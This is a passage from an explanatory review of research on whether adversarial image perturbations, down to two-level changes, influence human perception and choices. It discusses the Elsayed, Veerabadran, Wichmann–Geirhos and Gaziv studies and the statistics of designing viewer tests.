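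An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference unless the data show one. A small study rarely has enough data to do that, so it tends to favour the attacker's claim that there is none. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends the equivalence test described earlier. Under that test, researchers can call the pictures equivalent only if the data rule out a difference beyond the chosen margin, which a small study will usually fail to do.

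In their procedure, participants rate each image from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and the margin is 0.2 points. Simulations based on their first three experiments suggested that 50 participants, each rating 50 real and 50 modified images, would give stable averages. One such study costs about £215, so cost is not a good reason to skip it. They developed the procedure for attacks with no pixel budget, but in principle it can also be used at 1/255 or 4/255.

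The acceptable detection rate depends on the use. A portrait owner may not mind if one viewer in ten notices slight grain. A ballot attacker needs a far lower rate, because the noise would be on every voter's ballot. Mahmood and colleagues give an average of 34,000 votes for a state legislative race in Nevada, so if one voter in a thousand noticed the noise, 34 people could complain. A test with six experts can't rule out that rate, because even if all six had looked at a properly mixed set of ballots and noticed no noise, the result would still be compatible with 39% of similar people noticing it. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one person in a thousand notices, a study would need about 3,000 viewers, none of whom noticed the noise.

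## Whether two-level changes influence people's choices

The viewer tests described so far measured whether people could see a change. A change they can't see may still affect what they think a picture shows. For example, someone may see no difference between two pictures but choose one of them slightly more often than chance when asked which looks more like a cat.

Asking people to name the object in a picture is a poor way to detect such a slight effect, because the object determines their answer. Experimenters have to reduce the object's influence, for instance by showing the picture very briefly or by asking a question that can't be answered by identifying the object.

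### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of high-contrast noise to limit further processing. Participants had to choose between two categories, such as dog and cat or spider and snake. The researchers had perturbed the pictures toward the wrong category, using ten networks so that the perturbations would transfer widely. They deliberately chose a budget large enough to notice on the screen: 32 levels, or eight times 4/255.

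Noise that strong could make any briefly seen picture harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers also tested the same perturbation flipped upside down. Flipping leaves its size unchanged and its texture much the same, but the perturbation no longer lines up with the photograph and hardly ever changes a network's answer. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up.

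In another condition, neither answer was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane with a 40-level perturbation toward "dog" and have to call it a dog or a cat. For all three pairs of categories, they chose the attack's target category more often than chance. The perturbation couldn't have worked by hiding the details that tell a dog from a cat, because the picture contained neither animal.

### Two versions of one picture

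Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested much smaller changes under more natural viewing conditions. Several of them had worked on the 2018 study, which they present again as Experiment 1, with an estimated rise in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points. They note that its budget was unusually large and that the attack may have obscured important parts of the picture that the inverted version left clear. When 50 other people judged the cats and dogs with no time limit, they still made more errors with the attack (13.5%) than with the control (8.9%).

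In Experiments 2 to 4, online participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side, with no time limit, and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Both versions showed the same object, so participants couldn't choose by identifying the object. The budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels.

| Experiment | Example photograph | The two versions | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves open |
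|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat | One pushed toward "cat", one pushed away from it | People answered at random because the question made no sense | People chose the sharper picture |
| 3 | An omelette | One pushed toward "cat", one with that perturbation flipped left to right | One perturbation was larger or had a different texture | People chose the picture that looked more distorted |
| 4 | An omelette | One pushed toward "cat", one pushed toward "truck" | People preferred one picture whatever the question | People read an odd question in different ways |

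The flipped perturbation in Experiment 3 contains the same changes as the original, so every norm is the same. But the two may not be equally visible, because a change that falls on fur in one version may fall on plain background in the other, where no texture masks it.

Experiment 4 deals with this by having participants choose the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Someone who always picked the more distorted picture would agree with the attack on one question and disagree on the other, averaging 50%. To score above 50%, participants had to change their choice depending on the question.

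Each participant answered 104 questions. Eight of these had an obvious answer, such as a choice between an unaltered picture of a dog and one of a cat. The program ended the session if a participant got one of the eight wrong, or two in Experiment 4.

### 52% against 85.3%

In all three experiments, people's choices leaned in the direction the attack was meant to push them. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for the average bias, in percentage points above 50%, and the effect size at the smallest budget.

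| Experiment | Participants | Average bias, all four budgets | Effect size at two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 389 | 3 to 5 points | 0.18 |
| 3 | 396 | 5 to 7 points | 0.20 |
| 4 | 389 | 5 to 7 points | 0.18 |

The bias grew with the budget in every experiment and was above chance for each target category analysed separately. With a budget of two levels, the bias was still statistically significant in every experiment after a correction for testing several budgets.

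In Experiment 4, participants chose in the predicted direction on 52% of trials with two-level changes. Veerabadran and colleagues compare this with 85.3% for a neural network that they hadn't used to make the images, but they don't make clear whether that figure is also for two-level changes.

At two levels, 52% of people's choices went with the attack and 48% went against it. Applying the same correction for guessing as in the portrait test, by subtracting the second figure from the first, suggests that the perturbation decided about 4% of choices. The other 96% would be 50/50 guesses. For the network, the same subtraction gives about 71%.

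The effect size, 0.18, is the average bias divided by the spread of the participants' scores. The average bias is two points, so the spread must be about 11 points. If each person judged 24 pairs at each budget, chance alone would produce a spread of about 10 points. Nearly all the variation between participants could therefore be chance, so we can't tell much from their scores about whether everyone was slightly influenced or a few people were influenced more. The average is more certain, probably between 51% and 53%, because there were so many participants.

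These perturbations also had advantages over an ordinary 2/255 attack. The researchers computed them on six networks together. Because they couldn't control how participants viewed the screen, they also made the perturbations work when the picture was rotated by up to 30 degrees, shrunk by up to half or shifted by up to a quarter of its width. These transformations would destroy a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, so the method should favour broader patterns, which people see more easily. A perturbation fitted to one model, like those in the captioning attacks, might influence people less.

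### Influence without noticing

In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, an account of their own research, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. They argue that people can use visual signals too weak for them to notice or feel confident about. In their example, a viewer sees a vase of flowers while some brain activity reflects a hint of cat.

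That explanation is plausible, but a participant could see faint texture in one of the omelettes and still feel that choosing the more cat-like one was arbitrary. In the one-second pair study, viewers called pairs different slightly more often at 2/255 than when the pictures were identical, and participants in the choice task had unlimited time with both versions in front of them. To show that the changes influence people who don't notice them, an experimenter would have to give the same people both tasks with the same pictures and find a bias in their choices among pairs they couldn't tell apart.

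Veerabadran and colleagues checked whether visible distortion explained their results. In a separate control experiment for Experiment 3, the pictures pushed toward a category looked more distorted than those with the flipped perturbation, but they found that people's choices in Experiment 3 weren't based on perceived distortion. They also found no credible evidence that more conspicuous perturbations, as measured by a version of SSIM, had a stronger influence. SSIM is unreliable for faint changes, so Experiment 4, where people's choices depended on the question they were asked, is stronger evidence against the distortion explanation.

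### Forced choices and odd questions

Participants had to pick a picture even if they thought neither looked at all like a cat. Some researchers prefer to let people decline to answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test in which people name the object in a degraded picture or answer "Cannot tell", because otherwise a lucky guess would look the same as recognition.

Guessing isn't a serious problem in the two-picture experiments, because guesses favour both pictures equally. They pull the result toward 50% and can't create a bias. Not letting people answer "neither" also makes the method sensitive, since people with only a faint leaning would probably choose that answer. But the result then applies only to people who have to choose and have almost nothing else to go on. People don't have to make such a choice when they see a picture of food on a menu, for example.

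A separate problem is that the question is strange. If participants had interpreted "cat-like" in unrelated ways, their answers would have scattered and the bias would have shrunk. But they could have shared a simple interpretation, such as "furrier". Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the question seems nonsensical and rely on all three experiments together, since it makes reasonable sense to ask which of two cats looks more cat-like.

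An earlier dispute shows how much results can depend on the answers participants are offered. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reported that people could predict how a network would label pictures that looked meaningless. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed the data. In experiments with 48 possible labels, about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance, but on average they agreed on only about 10% of pictures, compared with the 2% expected from guessing.

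Dujmović and colleagues then ran a test with four labels per picture. When the wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels also matched the picture's obvious features, that share fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, a glowing orange curve that the network labelled a volcano could equally suggest a table lamp or a lighter. People had apparently used colour and simple shapes to rule out unlikely labels.

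The same kind of guessing could explain part of Experiment 4. Each of its four category pairs matched an animal with a manufactured object: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock. A participant could therefore do slightly better than chance by associating soft, irregular texture with the animal and straight edges with the object. That would still be a real influence on people's choices in the direction the attack intended, but a much cruder one than seeing something cat-like in the image. Pairs of similar categories, such as cat and dog, would be a harder test. The 2018 study used such pairs and found an effect, but only at 32 and 40 levels.

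There is some evidence that edges in a perturbation influence people's choices. In Experiment 5, Veerabadran and colleagues compared 16-level perturbations from convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, with those from self-attention networks, which relate distant parts of it to one another. When asked which version looked more like the target, people clearly favoured the one from the self-attention networks, with an effect size of 0.91. Those perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to prefer the picture whose perturbation had more of them, though the correlation was only 0.16.

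Veerabadran and colleagues would probably not see this as an objection. They conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images, and an association between soft texture and animals is one such pattern. The disagreement would be about how similar the effect is to recognising a cat.

### Bananas and crocodiles

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, argue that adversarial images in the strict sense almost certainly don't exist for people. Their paper came out a few months before the two-level experiments, so their criticism addresses the 2018 study.

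They start from the definition used for machines, which requires that an attacker be able to change any correctly classified image, within a small budget, so that it is classified as any category chosen in advance. With a budget of 0.01 on the 0 to 1 scale, about two and a half levels, they made a standard classifier label a photograph of bananas as a crocodile. They believe no change of that size could make a person do the same, and call this the "crocodile conjecture".

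The 2018 experiment falls well short of this standard. The participants saw pictures so briefly that they were right only about 75% of the time even without an attack, and they chose between similar categories. Wichmann and Geirhos accept that perturbations of intermediate size are more than arbitrary noise to people. But they object to equating a small influence on an already difficult judgement with what happens to networks, where the attack works even on easily recognized pictures of any subject.

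They say they would love to be proved wrong by an experiment in which people must choose between "banana" and "crocodile" after looking directly at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, with the budget at 0.01.

The two-level experiments don't pass that test and weren't designed to. Experiments 3 and 4 never offered the true category as an answer. People made relatively few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single pictures, even at 16 levels, which is more than six times the budget in the conjecture. Elsayed and Mozer likewise say that people still see the original object clearly.

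Elsayed and colleagues had already argued in 2018 for a looser definition, in which an adversarial image is one designed to cause a mistake. The change can be visible, and the image can fool people as well as machines. They argued that requiring changes to be imperceptible would rule out adversarial images for people by definition, because making someone see a cat as a dog changes what they perceive. Their definition includes an image of a spider designed to make people briefly mistake it for a snake.

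So the two sides mostly agree about what people do but disagree about how much it matters. Wichmann and Geirhos ask whether a tiny change can overturn what a person plainly sees, and nothing in the two-level results suggests that it can. Veerabadran and colleagues ask whether people respond at all to the signals that mislead networks. A 2% lean is enough to show that they do, but it is also compatible with very large differences between human and machine vision. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for these differences, including people's richer visual experience, their sense of three-dimensional structure and the feedback connections in the brain.

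### Larger changes that do alter the answer

Perturbations from an adversarially trained network can greatly change people's answers. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people photographs of animals for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine categories. With the best of the adversarially trained networks and an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the perturbation targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had very little effect.

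Random changes with the same L2 norm raised people's error rate only from 11.6% to 13.4%, according to the supplement, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, so the effect wasn't just due to heavy noise. In a test with an L2 budget of 20, the effect persisted when people saw the pictures for as long as 800 milliseconds, so it didn't depend on a very short glimpse.

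The changes that Gaziv and colleagues call "low-norm" are far larger than budgets of 1/255 and 4/255 allow. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, an L2 norm of 30 is a root-mean-square change of about 20 levels, whereas a 4/255 perturbation has an L2 norm of at most 6.09. Even with the most effective network, the attack needed a norm of about 9 before people chose the target animal 10% of the time, so this experiment doesn't refute the crocodile conjecture.

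The results make the difference between people and networks look more like one of degree. The attack needed only about twice the strength to disrupt people's answers as much as those of a similar network hardened by adversarial training. This training makes a network ignore many of the faint patterns that people ignore, so an attack on it has to alter features that people also use.

Later papers report similar effects. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) finds that common attacks produce images that also fool people, in contrast to the 2018 finding that people with enough time usually answer correctly. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks at 8/255 that fooled an unusually resistant model and "not infrequently" seemed to change what a person would see, though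 it reports no formal viewer test. If that is right, benchmarks count some of such models' answers as errors when the original label no longer clearly applies.

These papers are about what people call a picture when they can name it freely or choose the right answer. They don't repeat the test for slight preferences with two-level changes, so they neither confirm nor undermine the 52% result.

### From 52% to manipulation, and down to one level

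Veerabadran and colleagues worry that a weak effect on each person could still be reliable across a population, and that software could produce images with this effect on a huge scale. They mention that such images might make a politician look more trustworthy, but they tested only physical categories such as cats and trucks. A two-point bias among people with no other basis for choosing is also weak evidence of how voters would behave, since voters usually have many reasons for their choices.

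Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, raised the same worry in a talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*. He showed the audience a pair of pictures altered by at most two levels and asked which looked more like a cat. He estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the picture that the attack had pushed toward "cat", a split of roughly 60 to 40. This bias is much larger than the experiments found, but he used only one pair of pictures, and people could see how their neighbours were voting.

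The experiments did not test a budget of 1/255. If the bias shrinks in proportion to the budget, it would be about one percentage point at 1/255, so people would choose in the predicted direction about 51% of the time. If scores varied as much as in Experiment 4, a study would need about 950 participants, each judging 24 pairs at that budget, to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias.
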